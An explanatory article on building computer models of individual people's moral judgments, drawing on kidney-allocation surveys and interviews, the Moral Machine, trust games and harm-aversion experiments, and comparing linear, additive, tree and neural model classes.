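# Modelling individual people's moral judgments

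## How is a computer model of moral judgments built?

A computer model of moral judgments is a rule, written as a formula or a program, that takes the description of a choice and predicts which option a person would judge morally right. Researchers have built such models for the allocation of donor kidneys, for driverless cars facing an unavoidable crash, and for the delivery of surplus food to food banks. The usual motive is practical. If software is going to make these choices, or advise on them, its designers would like it to follow the values of the people affected. Many of the models describe a whole population at once. Others describe one person at a time, because people who look at the same two patients can decide by quite different rules, as Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) found in the interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*

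Nearly all this work starts from the pairwise comparison, a question asking which of two options should be chosen. The standard procedure, as Flanigan and Si (2026) describe it in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, is to ask a person many such questions, often with no way to decline, and then find a formula whose choices match the answers as closely as possible. They point out that this procedure assumes both that answers about single cases show how a person wants a decision rule to behave overall and that people can always decide. For example, someone who mainly wants no group of patients to lose out across the whole system has no obvious way to express this in a choice between two individuals.

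In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, part of a series of studies at Duke University, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked online participants which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In one pair, patient A would gain 10 years of life from the transplant, has one elderly dependent, has waited 5 years, could work 20 hours a week afterwards and is underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, has no elderly dependents, has waited 3 years, could work 40 hours and is obese. The researchers meant this pair to divide people, and participants chose A 52.9% of the time.

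Each recorded fact about a patient, such as years on the waiting list, is called a feature. The model receives only these features, so whoever chooses them has already made a moral decision about what may count.

### From features to a choice

The commonest kind of model gives each option a score. It multiplies every feature by a weight, which expresses how much one more unit of that feature counts for or against the patient, and adds up the results. The Bradley–Terry model then turns the two scores, S(A) and S(B), into the chance that A is the one chosen:

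P(A over B) = exp(S(A)) / (exp(S(A)) + exp(S(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(S(B) − S(A)))

Here exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Only the difference between the scores matters, so equal scores give a chance of one half, and adding the same amount to both scores does not change the chance. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo introduced the model in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalized it in 1952. According to Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, its uses now range from sports rankings to training large language models on people's choices between two responses.

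Because only differences count, the model can use A's features minus B's. The weights below and the body-weight scale, which runs from 0 (underweight) to 3 (obese), are invented for illustration.

| Feature | A minus B | Invented weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | −10 | 0.10 | −1.0 |
| Elderly dependents | +1 | 0.60 | +0.6 |
| Years waiting | +2 | 0.30 | +0.6 |
| Weekly work hours | −20 | 0.01 | −0.2 |
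| Body weight, in steps | −3 | −0.10 | +0.3 |
| Difference in score | | | +0.3 |

The chance of choosing A is therefore 1 / (1 + exp(−0.3)), or 1 / 1.741, which is about 57%. A second invented person has the same weights, except that each year of life gained counts 0.20. The first row becomes −2.0, the difference in score falls to −0.7, and the chance of choosing A drops to about 33%. The two people agree on which facts count for or against a patient, but the first would more often give the kidney to A and the second to B.

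### Fitting and testing

Researchers fit a model to people's answers by searching for the weights, or the scores, that make those answers most probable. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example with three patients and 100 answers for each pair. Patient a beats b 63 times and c 72 times, while b beats c 58 times. The paper uses an older form of the model, where each patient has a positive strength (the exponential of the score above) and the chance of winning is that strength divided by the sum of the two patients' strengths. With a's strength set at 1.00, the best fit gives b 0.57 and c 0.40. The fitted model predicts 64, 71 and 59 wins. It cannot match all three counts exactly because only two numbers, the strengths of b and c, can be adjusted.

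Before fitting a model, the researcher must choose a set of candidate rules, called the hypothesis class. All weighted sums of the five kidney features form one class, and all decision trees (chains of yes-or-no questions) over the same features form another. *A Simplified Learning Model*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Delaware, explains that the class must be restricted in advance because a method that can pick any rule may overfit, meaning it picks a rule that fits the known answers perfectly but does badly on new ones. However, a restricted class may contain no rule that matches how the person decides, a problem called misspecification. For example, if someone prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a, no set of scores can reproduce those preferences, however many answers the researcher collects.

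To detect overfitting, researchers hold some answers back, fit the model on the rest, and count how often it predicts the held-out answers correctly. Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, did this with two sets of Duke kidney data, using 80% of the answers for fitting and 20% for testing. With XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, models of single participants averaged 91.9% accuracy on the first data set, against 91.5% for one model of the whole group. On the second set, the group model was more accurate, at 90.9% against 89.9%. With the other two methods they tried, the individual models were more accurate on both sets, by less than two percentage points.

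There are two reasons to be cautious about these high figures. Six scenarios were repeated across sessions, so the same pair of patients could appear in both the data used to fit the models and the data used to test them. The data also included participants' locations and response times, which may have let the group model tell some people apart, so the comparison is less clean than the labels "individual" and "group" suggest.

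### One model for everyone, or one each

The Moral Machine, an online survey about driverless cars, made this field widely known. In each scenario, a car's brakes have failed, and the visitor chooses whether it should stay on course or swerve, with different victims either way. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of victims, their ages, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The main results were averages over all visitors. For example, the chance of being spared was 0.49 higher for young characters than for old ones. The team also compared countries and demographic groups, but each session had only 13 scenarios, which provided very little data about any one person.

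There are three ways to build a model from such data. A population-level model has a single set of weights, fitted to everyone's answers together. An individual model is fitted only to one person's answers, so each person has a separate model. A hierarchical model also gives each person their own weights, but treats them as draws from a shared group distribution, whose average and spread it estimates from everyone's answers. When someone has answered only a few questions, their estimated weights stay close to the group average. As they answer more, the estimates move toward the weights that best fit their own answers.

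A population-level model can give the same prediction whether individual people are undecided or disagree with each other. If it predicts a 57% chance that patient A will be chosen, everyone might be close to undecided, or 57% of people might always choose A and the rest never would. Models of individual people can distinguish these cases if there are enough answers per person.

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, tested all three designs on Moral Machine data. They took the first 13 answers from each of 10,000 respondents, fitted the models to eight of each person's answers and predicted the other five, for groups of 4 to 128 people. The separate models did not improve as the group grew, because one person's answers did not affect anyone else's weights. The hierarchical model improved steadily and outperformed both alternatives.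 Part of its strength is that it can learn which weights go together. In a group where people who value infants highly also value pregnant women highly, a person's answer about one is evidence of how they value the other.

Eight answers give a separate model little to learn from, though. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) likewise attributes the low accuracy of individual models on this data set to the 13 comparisons per respondent. The Duke participants could answer up to 600 questions each, so Kim and colleagues' result does not show which design would work better for them.

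### The kidney weights of 2020

Freedman and colleagues give the clearest example of using a population-level model to make a decision. They studied kidney exchange, in which patients who have a willing but medically incompatible donor swap donors with one another. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that gives the most patients a kidney. When several sets tie, the standard algorithm chooses among them arbitrarily. The researchers wanted to break the ties with the public's moral judgments.

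The researchers first asked 100 people recruited online which attributes of a patient an allocation policy morally ought to take into account, and which it ought not. People most often named age as something to take into account, with 80 mentions for and 10 against, though the instructions had used age as an example. Health behaviour such as drinking had 53 for and 5 against, and general health had 44 for and 9 against. The researchers left out dependents, which came a distant fourth, and used the top three attributes to make eight patient profiles: 30 or 70 years old, one drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and either skin cancer in remission or no other major illness. A new group of 289 people then judged all 28 possible pairs.

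The researchers pooled all 8,092 resulting answers to fit a single Bradley–Terry strength for each profile. The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank had a strength of 1.000. The 30-year-old who rarely drank but had cancer in remission had 0.236, and the healthy 30-year-old who drank heavily had 0.103. The 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission had the lowest strength, 0.003.

The algorithm first found the largest possible number of transplants. It then solved the problem again, requiring that no fewer patients receive a kidney, and used these weights to pick the solution with the highest total. In simulations of five years of matching, about 61.7% of pairs found a match with or without the weights, but the weights changed which pairs did. The standard algorithm matched all eight profiles at about the same rate, while the weighted one matched the top profile nearly twice as often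 as the bottom one. Almost all of the change was among pairs with hard-to-match blood types.

The sizes of the weights mattered very little. When the researchers replaced them with evenly spaced numbers from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order, the matches were almost the same. This is reassuring, because a weight of 0.236 against 1.000 reflects how often people chose one patient over another, and it would be a mistake to conclude that one life is worth four of the other. Freedman and colleagues called the work a proof of concept and did not recommend these weights for a real exchange, which would need patients, doctors and other stakeholders to help set them.

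Freedman, the study's lead author, objected to the pooling. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) points out that in a tie between the healthy light drinker of 30 and the healthy heavy drinker of 30, the algorithm will always choose the light drinker, although some respondents chose the heavy drinker. The fitted strengths imply that about 9% of answers (0.103 / 1.103) would favor the heavy drinker. Freedman's remedy was to fit a distribution of weights to the same survey and draw a new set at random for each patient-donor pair entering the exchange. This brings the spread of opinion into the algorithm, but the randomly drawn weights do not belong to any particular respondent, so the method differs from building a model of each person and then combining the models into a policy.

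### What a correct prediction leaves open

A model can correctly predict a person's answer even if the person reached it by a different method. For example, someone might simply count the features in each patient's favour. Patient A has the longer wait, a dependent and, if it counts as an advantage, the lower body weight. Patient B has the advantage in years of life gained and working hours. The count is three to two for A, and the invented weights in the table also favour A. If B would gain 25 years instead of 20, the count stays the same and this person still picks A, but the weighted model's chance for A falls to 45%, so it predicts B.

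Process fidelity is how closely the steps a model follows to reach an answer match the steps the person uses. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* that it matters most in fields like medicine, where people expect a machine to justify a decision much as a human would. A high score on held-out answers is weak evidence of process fidelity if the test contains few cases where competing models of the person's reasoning predict different answers.

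A model can predict a person's moral judgment accurately even if that judgment is wrong. *Computational ethics*, by Awad, Levine and colleagues, draws the standard distinction between descriptive ethics, which studies what people believe to be right and how they come to believe it, and normative ethics, which studies what is right. The two can give conflicting answers. In 2017 a German government commission on automated driving ruled out any choice between victims on the basis of age, while visitors to the Moral Machine strongly favoured the young. A perfect model of those visitors would often break the German rule, but its accuracy would not be an argument against the rule. The Moral Machine team accepted this, writing that public preferences should not necessarily be "the primary arbiter of ethical policy".

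## Do people differ enough to need separate models?

Two people who disagree about which patient should get a kidney may consider different facts, weigh the same facts differently, or combine them by different rules. Separate models are worth building only if these differences are stable and change people's answers often enough to matter. Interviews can reveal the differences, but to measure their effect, researchers need people to judge the same pairs of patients many times.

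### Twenty interviews about kidneys

Between January and July 2024, Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 people in the United States online. They recruited them through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants, and did not require experience of kidney disease. Each participant imagined joining a hospital committee that was writing new rules for allocating kidneys. The interviewer explained what dialysis involves, including that patients live on it for 5 to 10 years on average, and asked which facts about a patient should count and which should not. The participant then compared three pairs of patients while thinking aloud.

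For the first comparison, a short program took two features that the participant had just called relevant and made each favour a different patient, with everything else equal. Someone who had named dependents and waiting time might have to choose between a patient with three dependents who had waited 1 year and a patient with none who had waited 7. The other two comparisons were the same for everyone and came from the survey by Boerstler and colleagues, where many people had given different answers to them on different days. In one, 14 participants chose patient A, who would gain 25 years of life and has two dependents, over B, who would gain 20 years and has one dependent, but has waited two years longer. In the other, 12 participants chose A, the underweight patient with 10 years to gain and one dependent, over B, the obese patient with 20 years to gain and none.

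Two of the researchers coded the transcripts independently, discussed where they differed, and then grouped the codes into themes with their colleagues. This method, reflexive thematic analysis, is good for finding different ways of reasoning, but it isn't designed to measure how common each one is, so the study's counts are rough.

Nearly all participants raised age without prompting, and nearly all ruled out race, gender, religion and sexual orientation. They disagreed about much of the rest. Twelve thought dependents were relevant, mostly because the kidney would then help more people. Others thought this was unfair to people without children, or medically irrelevant. Participants also disagreed about criminal record, obesity and past drinking or smoking. Even those who agreed that drinking mattered had different reasons. Some took it as a sign of how well the patient would look after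 the new kidney, while others held patients responsible for their past drinking. These reasons could lead to different judgments about a patient who drank heavily but stopped years ago.

Participants who agreed that a feature was relevant could still count it differently. Three considered only whether a patient had any dependents, not how many. One of them, P18, was unwilling to weigh two children losing a parent against one, whereas P4 counted an extra dependent in a patient's favour. Two other participants gave weight to dependents only if they were young. Four participants considered waiting time only once it reached the 5 to 10 years that the interviewer had given for survival on dialysis. To them, a patient who has waited 4 years has no advantage over one who has waited 1, but a patient who has waited 7 years has an advantage over both. Half of the 20 participants used a threshold or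 some similar transformation.

People decided quickly when every feature they cared about favoured the same patient, and diverged most when the features conflicted. Eight participants then relied on a single prominent feature, though not all on the same one. In the 10-or-20-year pair, P5 said they were undecided and chose B based on years of life, while P13 thought the advantages on each side cancelled out and chose A based on the longer wait. Four others tallied points. In the 25-or-20-year pair, P15 gave A three points (dependents, years of life, normal weight) and B two (working hours and waiting time), then added that dependents and years of life mattered more anyway.

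Some of the rules were more elaborate. P4 compared years of life first and considered dependents only if the two patients were close. P3 valued waiting time but would overrule it for someone about to die, calling this "triage". P17 gave waiting time more weight in one pair than in the other because the patients in that pair seemed closer on everything else. The researchers could not reduce a few participants' reasoning to any clear rule, and four participants changed their opinions during the conversation.

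Keswani and colleagues conclude that models should simulate each person's moral decision process, using candidate rules varied enough to fit different people. Their interviews give some support for this by showing that people's rules vary, but the sample was small, leaned liberal, and included 13 women and 4 men. Each person made only three choices, two of them picked because people found them hard. Participants' stated reasons may also differ from their real ones, and when asked to describe their strategy, many confused it with the policy they would recommend to a hospital.

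Three choices are also too few to show how often differences in people's reasoning change who gets the kidney. P4 and P18 both chose A in the 25-or-20-year pair, though P4 considered dependents, years of life and weight, while P18 considered only years of life. A population-level model that predicted A would have been right about both.

### How much could a separate model gain?

The survey by Boerstler and colleagues allows an estimate because its participants judged six of the pairs up to 20 times over two weeks. Three of these pairs divided people and three did not. The comparison below is simple arithmetic on both sets of published figures, which Boerstler and colleagues do not use to compare the two kinds of model.

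A population-level model makes one prediction for each pair of patients, so it can be right at most as often as people make the majority's choice. An individual model can predict each person's usual choice, so its accuracy is limited only by that person's response stability, the share of repeated presentations on which they choose the patient they choose most often. The difference between these two limits is the most that separate models could add.

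| Pair (years of life gained by A and B) | Majority share: limit for one model | Average response stability: limit for separate models | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 or 20 years | 63.2% | 85.8% | 22.6 points |
| 10 or 20 years | 52.9% | 86.4% | 33.5 points |
| 5 or 10 years | 71.9% | 87.9% | 16.0 points |
| Three undisputed pairs, averaged | 99.5% | 99.3% | none |

Across the three disputed pairs, a perfect population-level model would be right 62.7% of the time on average, and perfect individual models 86.7%. On the undisputed pairs, individual models would bring no improvement. Stability there is slightly lower than the majority share, presumably because one figure is based on a count of answers and the other is an average across people.

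The almost even split in the 10-or-20-year pair comes mostly from people who hold fairly settled and opposite views. People matched their own usual answer 86.4% of the time. If everyone had answered almost at random, they would have matched it only about 60% of the time.

The 24-point average is still an upper limit, for two reasons. A person's usual answer is known only after they have judged the pair many times, but a working model has to infer it from their answers about other patients. The stability figure is also slightly too high, because it cannot fall below 50%. Someone who answered by tossing a coin 20 times would appear, on average, to be about 59% stable.

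The gain in practice would depend on how often such cases arise, and the researchers designed these three pairs to provoke disagreement. If one pair in ten were as divisive as these and the rest were undisputed, separate models could add at most 2.4 points of accuracy overall. If half were, they could add up to 12. This may be part of why Sheraz and colleagues found individual and group models within two points of each other on the Duke data, where the researchers had generated most of the pairs at random.

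Boerstler and colleagues also compared participants on all 5.76 million pairs of patients that the five features allow, using a model fitted to each participant's answers. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, two participants' models picked the same patient in 73.4% of pairs on average. Agreement ranged from 49.8%, about what coin tosses would give, to 96.1%.

They then fitted a separate model to each session of a single participant. Two such models agreed on 79.6% of pairs, only about six points more than models of different people did. This result surprised the researchers and seems to count against the idea that each person has a distinct model, but the comparison is uneven. Each single-session model was fitted to about 60 answers, while the models of different people used all of each person's sessions, up to 600 answers. To see how much disagreement sparse data can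 cause, the researchers simulated participants who always followed one fixed rule. Models fitted to those participants' separate sessions agreed on only 88.6% of pairs. Sparse data therefore explain a good part of the apparent disagreement between one person's sessions, but much less of the disagreement between different people.

### Strategies in games with real stakes

The kidney participants had nothing to lose by their choices, but people also follow distinct moral strategies when real money is at stake. In *The computational and neural substrates of moral strategies in social decision-making*, van Baar, Chang and Sanfey (2019) used a modified trust game to separate strategies that usually lead to the same behaviour. 57 students in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, played the game for 80 rounds in a brain scanner.

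In each round an anonymous investor has 10 tokens and sends some of them to the participant. The investor believes that the experimenter multiplies this sum by four on the way. In fact the factor is four in half of the rounds, two in a quarter and six in a quarter, and only the participant knows which. The participant then decides how many tokens to send back. Suppose the investor sends all 10 tokens and expects half of the supposed 40 in return. The strategies then predict these repayments:

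| Strategy | 20 tokens arrive | 40 tokens arrive | 60 tokens arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt aversion: return what the investor expects | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Inequity aversion: split the money equally | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Moral opportunism: follow whichever of these two rules costs less | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Greed: keep everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In an ordinary trust game, which has only the middle column, the first three strategies look identical. The hidden factor pulls them apart. To measure each participant's strategy, van Baar and colleagues used one formula with two personal numbers, Θ (theta) and Φ (phi). The participant chooses the repayment that gives the highest value of

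U = Θ × payoff − (1 − Θ) × min(guilt + Φ, inequity − Φ)

Payoff is the share of the received tokens that the participant keeps. Guilt grows as the repayment falls short of what the investor expects, and inequity grows as the split moves away from equal. A high Θ represents greed. When Φ is zero, only the smaller of guilt and inequity counts, which produces opportunism. A negative Φ shifts the person toward guilt aversion, and a positive Φ toward inequity aversion.

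By this measure, 24 participants were inequity-averse, 21 opportunistic, 7 greedy and 5 guilt-averse. The researchers fitted the formula to four-fifths of each person's rounds, and it accounted for an average of 86% of the variation in repayments in the remaining fifth. The formula also did better than models with a single motive, including one in which everyone dislikes inequity but each person has their own degree of greed. Varying only the strength of a shared motive was therefore not enough to capture how people differed. A replication with 102 people gave the same ranking of models and a similar mix of strategies.

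The scans also suggest that people may repay similar amounts through different processes, much as P4 and P18 both chose patient A for different reasons. When the factor was four, the three non-greedy groups repaid similar amounts, but people with similar strategies had more similar patterns of activity in 27 of the 200 brain regions examined.

Other experiments measure how much each person will give up to avoid causing pain. PsyPost's *Most people would rather harm themselves than others for profit* (2014) describes one by Molly Crockett and colleagues at University College London. Eighty people each made 150 to 160 choices between combinations of money and mildly painful electric shocks, such as £10 with 7 shocks or £15 with 10. The person choosing always got the money, but in half of the trials a stranger would receive the shocks. On average, people gave up 20p per shock to spare themselves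 and 40p to spare the stranger.

Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018), in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, set out the model behind this work. The value of taking the more harmful option is

V = (1 − κ) × extra money − κ × extra shocks

where κ (kappa) is the person's harm aversion, between 0 and 1, with separate values for shocks to oneself and to others. In the example, the harmful option brings £5 more and 3 more shocks. An invented person with κ = 0.2 values it at 4.0 − 0.6 = +3.4 and will probably take it. With κ = 0.7 the value is 1.5 − 2.1 = −0.6, and the person will more often refuse. A further formula, of the same shape as the Bradley–Terry model, turns V into a probability.

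*Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (Crockett, Siegel and colleagues, 2015) estimated these numbers from 172 choices per person. A version of the model that also allows for a stronger reaction to losses than to gains correctly predicted 84% of choices in a group of 89 volunteers and 85% in a group of 86. The study was designed to test two drugs, and these accuracy figures don't measure how much worse one shared κ would have done. Yu and colleagues link this kind of choice to moral judgment, reporting that people's own harm aversion affected how much weight they gave to pain and profit when they blamed others for making it.

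A personal number like this may hold only for the conditions in which researchers measured it. In the 2015 experiments, volunteers who took citalopram, an antidepressant, valued a shock to someone else at 73p on average, compared with 44p for those on a placebo. *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference* reports that people's greater reluctance to harm others than themselves effectively disappeared when the choices involved losing money instead of gaining it. Someone's κ for gains may therefore be a poor guide to their choices about losses, and either κ may be a poor guide to their views on moral questions involving kidneys.

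### One model, or a few?

Recent work on modelling moral judgments tends to assume large individual differences from the start. Cousins and colleagues fitted all their kidney models person by person, citing substantial variation between people's judgments. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gives the same reason for testing whether a language model can adapt to one person's past choices. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026), which studies how individuals label the moral content of texts, cites older studies in which people from different countries judged the same scenarios differently. These are reasons for doing the research, and they add little to the measurements of how much people differ.

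There is a reasonable case for a single model. Most disagreement may be confined to a minority of cases, and people can be harder to divide than researchers expect. In a smaller first study with 19 participants and four features, Boerstler and colleagues designed three pairs to be controversial, but agreement fell below their 75% threshold on only one. Collecting enough answers from each person is also hard. Of the 82 people they recruited for the larger study, 29 answered all 600 questions and 30 answered fewer than half. A model fitted to one person's answers also fits that person's mistakes and passing moods, many of which cancel out when answers are pooled.

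People also describe how they decide in somewhat similar ways. Keswani and colleagues showed their participants five descriptions of decision strategies, and most said that giving each feature a priority weight came closest to their own strategy, although they could rank the weights only roughly. People may therefore share a form of rule.

A single model is enough for some purposes, such as when a hospital wants to know what proportion of the public would favour patient A. But pooling people's judgments averages out their convictions along with their mistakes, because it doesn't distinguish between the two. Boerstler and colleagues note that pooling can dilute minority opinions and may be the wrong approach for a tool meant to reflect its user's values.

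One compromise would be to sort people into a few groups whose members decide alike, fit one model to each group, and use a handful of answers to assign each new person to a group. The best support for this approach comes from the trust game. *Stable distribution of reciprocity motives in a population* (van Baar, Klaassen and colleagues, 2020) compared three separate samples and found broadly the same mix of strategies in each, with inequity aversion and opportunism the two most common. One sample played a reversed version of the game, in which the investor's belief varied and the true factor stayed at four. The mix in that sample differed somewhat from the mix in one of the other samples, but not significantly from the mix in the other.

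Individuals were fairly consistent as well. One group played two blocks of rounds with different sets of factors, and 74 people kept the same strategy in both. Between the two blocks, their values of Θ had a correlation of 0.95 and their values of Φ a correlation of 0.66. The labels also fit how players said they had decided. Inequity-averse players reported giving more weight than the others to an even split, and greedy players reported giving more weight to keeping the money. Guilt-averse players reported the most weight on the investor's expectations, though not significantly more than the opportunists did.

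The types are not sharply separated. In the 2019 study, van Baar and colleagues found them by simulating 10,201 combinations of Θ and Φ and having a program sort the results into four clusters. Many participants fell near the borders, some closer to a border than to other members of their own group. One model per type would describe these people poorly, while a model that gives each person their own Θ and Φ would not have to group them at all. In the second block of the 2020 study, the mixed formula did not fit significantly better than inequity aversion alone, so the benefit of including several motives depends on the task.

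To test types in kidney allocation, researchers would need to check whether types identified from some pairs of patients predict people's answers to other pairs. Neither the interviews nor the repeated surveys examined this. Fitting types to known answers is easy. For a single pair, two types, one choosing A and the other B, capture every person's usual answer. For the three disputed pairs together, eight types would be enough, one for each combination of answers.

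A kidney model built on types of people would probably still need personal settings within each type. Keswani and colleagues describe only a few forms of rule in their interviews, and "decide by one prominent feature" looks like a natural type, but P5 and P13 both decided that way and gave the kidney to different patients. With five features, there are five choices for the most prominent one and 120 possible orders of importance. People can also differ in the threshold they set for waiting time and in whether they count a second dependent.

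## Which common kinds of model can represent one person, and where do they fail?

In the kidney interviews, P5 let a single feature decide and P15 counted points. To model both people by the same method, a designer has to choose a hypothesis class before seeing their answers. A robust class would contain something close to each rule that people use, and the designer could find the right one from the answers one person is willing to give. If the class has no match for someone, the fitted model should still be wrong only in a few close cases. The person should also be able to inspect and correct the model.

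These aims conflict. A class of models wide enough to represent everyone overfits more easily, so it needs more answers from each person. A model short enough to read has to leave something out. A very flexible model can fit a person's oddities where there are data and still be badly wrong about patients unlike any in the data.

### Linear scores

A linear score is a weighted sum of the features, so five kidney features need only five weights. The person can read the weights as exchange rates, such as three years of life for one dependent, but each rate has to be the same everywhere on the scale.

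Suppose someone chooses a patient with one dependent over a patient with none who would live five years longer, but does not choose a patient with two dependents over a patient with one who would live one year longer. If each dependent has weight d and each year has weight y, the first choice requires d > 5y and the second requires d < y. The person also prefers more years to fewer when all else is equal, so y is positive and no value of d satisfies both conditions. Asking the same two questions again would not help. If y cannot be negative, the best Bradley–Terry fit to these two answers sets both weights to zero and gives each choice a 50% chance.

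The same model can do well on a larger test. Suppose the person's exact rule is that having any dependents is worth 5.5 years of life and further dependents are worth nothing. In each test pair, patient A has more dependents (1 against 0, 2 against 0, or 2 against 1) and patient B would gain more years, by a whole number from 1 to 20, which makes 60 pairs. The best linear score values a dependent at about 2.75 years and matches the person on 55 of the 60, or 92%. Its five errors include both of the judgments above, and they fall on the cases that show how this person thinks about dependents. If the test covers only gaps of 1 to 5 years, no linear score gets more than 10 of the 15 pairs right.

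Body weight causes a similar problem. P15 gave a patient a point for normal weight, but a single coefficient on a scale from underweight to obese must favour one end or the other. The designer could replace the scale with distance from normal weight, if they knew that the person thinks of it that way. Keswani and colleagues point out that linear models let the importance of each factor vary between people but assume that everyone combines the factors by adding them.

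### Decision trees and rule lists

A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions. A rule list is a simpler version that checks conditions in order and gives the answer for the first one that holds. Some trees score each patient separately, and the patient with the higher score is chosen. Others compare the two patients directly, with questions such as "Would B gain at least six more years than A?"

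A tree of this second kind exactly reproduces the judgments of the person with the 5.5-year rule. It checks whether A has any dependents, then whether B has any, and then whether the gap in years is large enough. The tree has seven questions in three layers and eight end points.

Trees can also represent people whose choices go in a circle, which no set of scores can do. P4's rule, which can be written as a two-line rule list, considers dependents only when years of life are close. Suppose "close" means less than five years apart (the interview gives no figure). Patient X would gain 20 years and has no dependents, Y would gain 16 and has one, and Z would gain 12 and has two. The rule picks Y over X and Z over Y, because the gap is four years each time and the chosen patient has more dependents. But it picks X over Z, because they are eight years apart and X would gain more.

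Decision trees are poor at representing gradual trade-offs. If someone values each dependent at three years of life, a linear score can represent that with one exchange rate. A tree has to break the same rule into steps, with another question for each step, and it needs even more questions if waiting time is also part of the trade-off. Keswani and colleagues warn that covering every moral situation might take an infeasibly large number of rules, and each person would need their own cut-offs. They suggest a hybrid that uses a linear score when the rules give no answer.

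### A curve for each feature

An additive model keeps the sum but replaces each weight with a curve:

S(patient) = f₁(years of life) + f₂(dependents) + f₃(years waiting) + …

The curve for dependents can jump by the equivalent of 5.5 years between zero and one dependent and then stay flat, so it can represent the threshold example. The curve for body weight can peak in the middle. The person can check each curve on a graph.

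Fitting a curve takes more data than fitting a single weight, unless the designer fixes the curve's shape in advance. For choices about money, *Neuro-computational foundations of moral preferences* divides a delayed sum by 1 + K × T, where T is how long the delay feels on a scale from 0 to 100 and K is a personal number. K ranged from about 0.00004 to 0.043. For a delay that feels like 50, the sum would keep 99.8% of its value for the most patient participant and about 32% for the least patient. One number per person thus produced very different curves, and the study used a model of the same structure for moral choices. However, everyone's curve must belong to the same family, so the model cannot represent someone who has a threshold.

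An additive model cannot represent feature interactions, where the importance of one feature depends on the value of another, however flexible its curves are. P2 and P11 thought that dependents mattered only if they were young, or if the patient was young enough to have young children. Suppose a person with this view compares two patients aged 35. A has one dependent, while B has none but would gain three more years of life. The person chooses A. If both patients were 70 and nothing else changed, the person would choose B, since a 70-year-old's children have probably grown up. In an additive model, age adds the same amount to both patients' scores within each pair, so the difference between their scores is the same at 35 and at 70. The model therefore has to predict the same choice for both pairs.

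A designer can fix this by adding a term for age multiplied by dependents, but has to know which term to add. The number of possible pairs grows from 10 with five features to 105 with 15.

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested plain linear models on simulated people whose decision rules such models cannot represent. The models became less accurate as the simulated people used more interactions between features. They also did fairly badly on simulated people who used small decision trees, and worse when the features took many values than when they were yes-or-no. Accuracy also fell when the simulated people relied on features that the model did not receive, which no choice of model class can fix. The paper also cites a philosophical objection from "The Additive Fallacy" (1988), in which Shelly Kagan uses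 contrasting cases to argue that the moral status of an act is not always the sum of separate contributions.

An additive model also fails, less obviously, when people ignore small differences. Seven of the 20 interviewees set aside a feature they cared about when the two patients were nearly level on it. P18, for example, dismissed a two-year gap in waiting time. For the model to ignore every two-year gap, its curve must have the same height at 1, 3, 5 and 7 years, which makes it ignore the six-year gap between 1 and 7 as well. The designer could instead base the curve on the gap between the patients, but the model would then treat 1 year against 4 the same as 4 years against 7. Those cases are quite different to someone who considers waiting time only from the fifth year onward. P2 and P18 both started counting at about five years and also disregarded small gaps.

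### Random forests and neural networks

A random forest fits each of its trees to a different random sample of the person's answers and uses the share of trees that pick A as the chance that the person chooses A. A neural network computes many weighted sums of the patients' features, applies a nonlinear function to each (for instance, replacing negative results with zero), and feeds the results into further weighted sums until it produces a single number. The nonlinear functions let the network represent thresholds and interactions, and a large enough network can approximate almost any rule.

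A person cannot check how a neural network models their judgments. Cousins and colleagues note that a network may learn that someone considers only whether there are any dependents, not how many, but this rule cannot be read from its weights. Software can generate explanations afterwards, but Keswani and colleagues doubt that these would earn much trust, because the network would still process information differently from a person.

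Flexible models can also break basic rules, such as the rule that the order in which two patients are presented should not affect which one is favoured. A forest or network may break this rule if it takes A's features and B's features as separate inputs. Linear and additive scores cannot, because they apply the same formula to both patients. A designer can fix the problem in a network by averaging its predictions for the two orders.

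The table compares the model classes on three of the rules from the interviews, each considered separately. The amounts to be learned are calculated for five features, with five possible values per feature in the additive model and ten units in the network's single middle layer.

| Kind of model | What it has to learn | Any dependents or none | Dependents matter only for young patients | Small gaps ignored |
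|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear score | 5 weights | No | No | No |
| Additive, curves over each patient's values | 20 heights | Yes | No | No |
| Tree over pairs, three layers | 7 questions, 8 answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Forest of 100 such trees | 700 questions, 800 answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Small neural network | 121 weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The small tree appears to do best on this table, which leaves out the gradual trade-offs that trees handle badly and linear scores handle with one number. Neither kind of model fits well when a person mixes the two approaches, as P15 did.

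### Readable models can still be wrong

Designers often prefer linear scores and trees in moral settings because people can read them. But people can read a model without recognising themselves in it. As Keswani and colleagues write, "interpretability by itself does not imply alignment with human decision-making".

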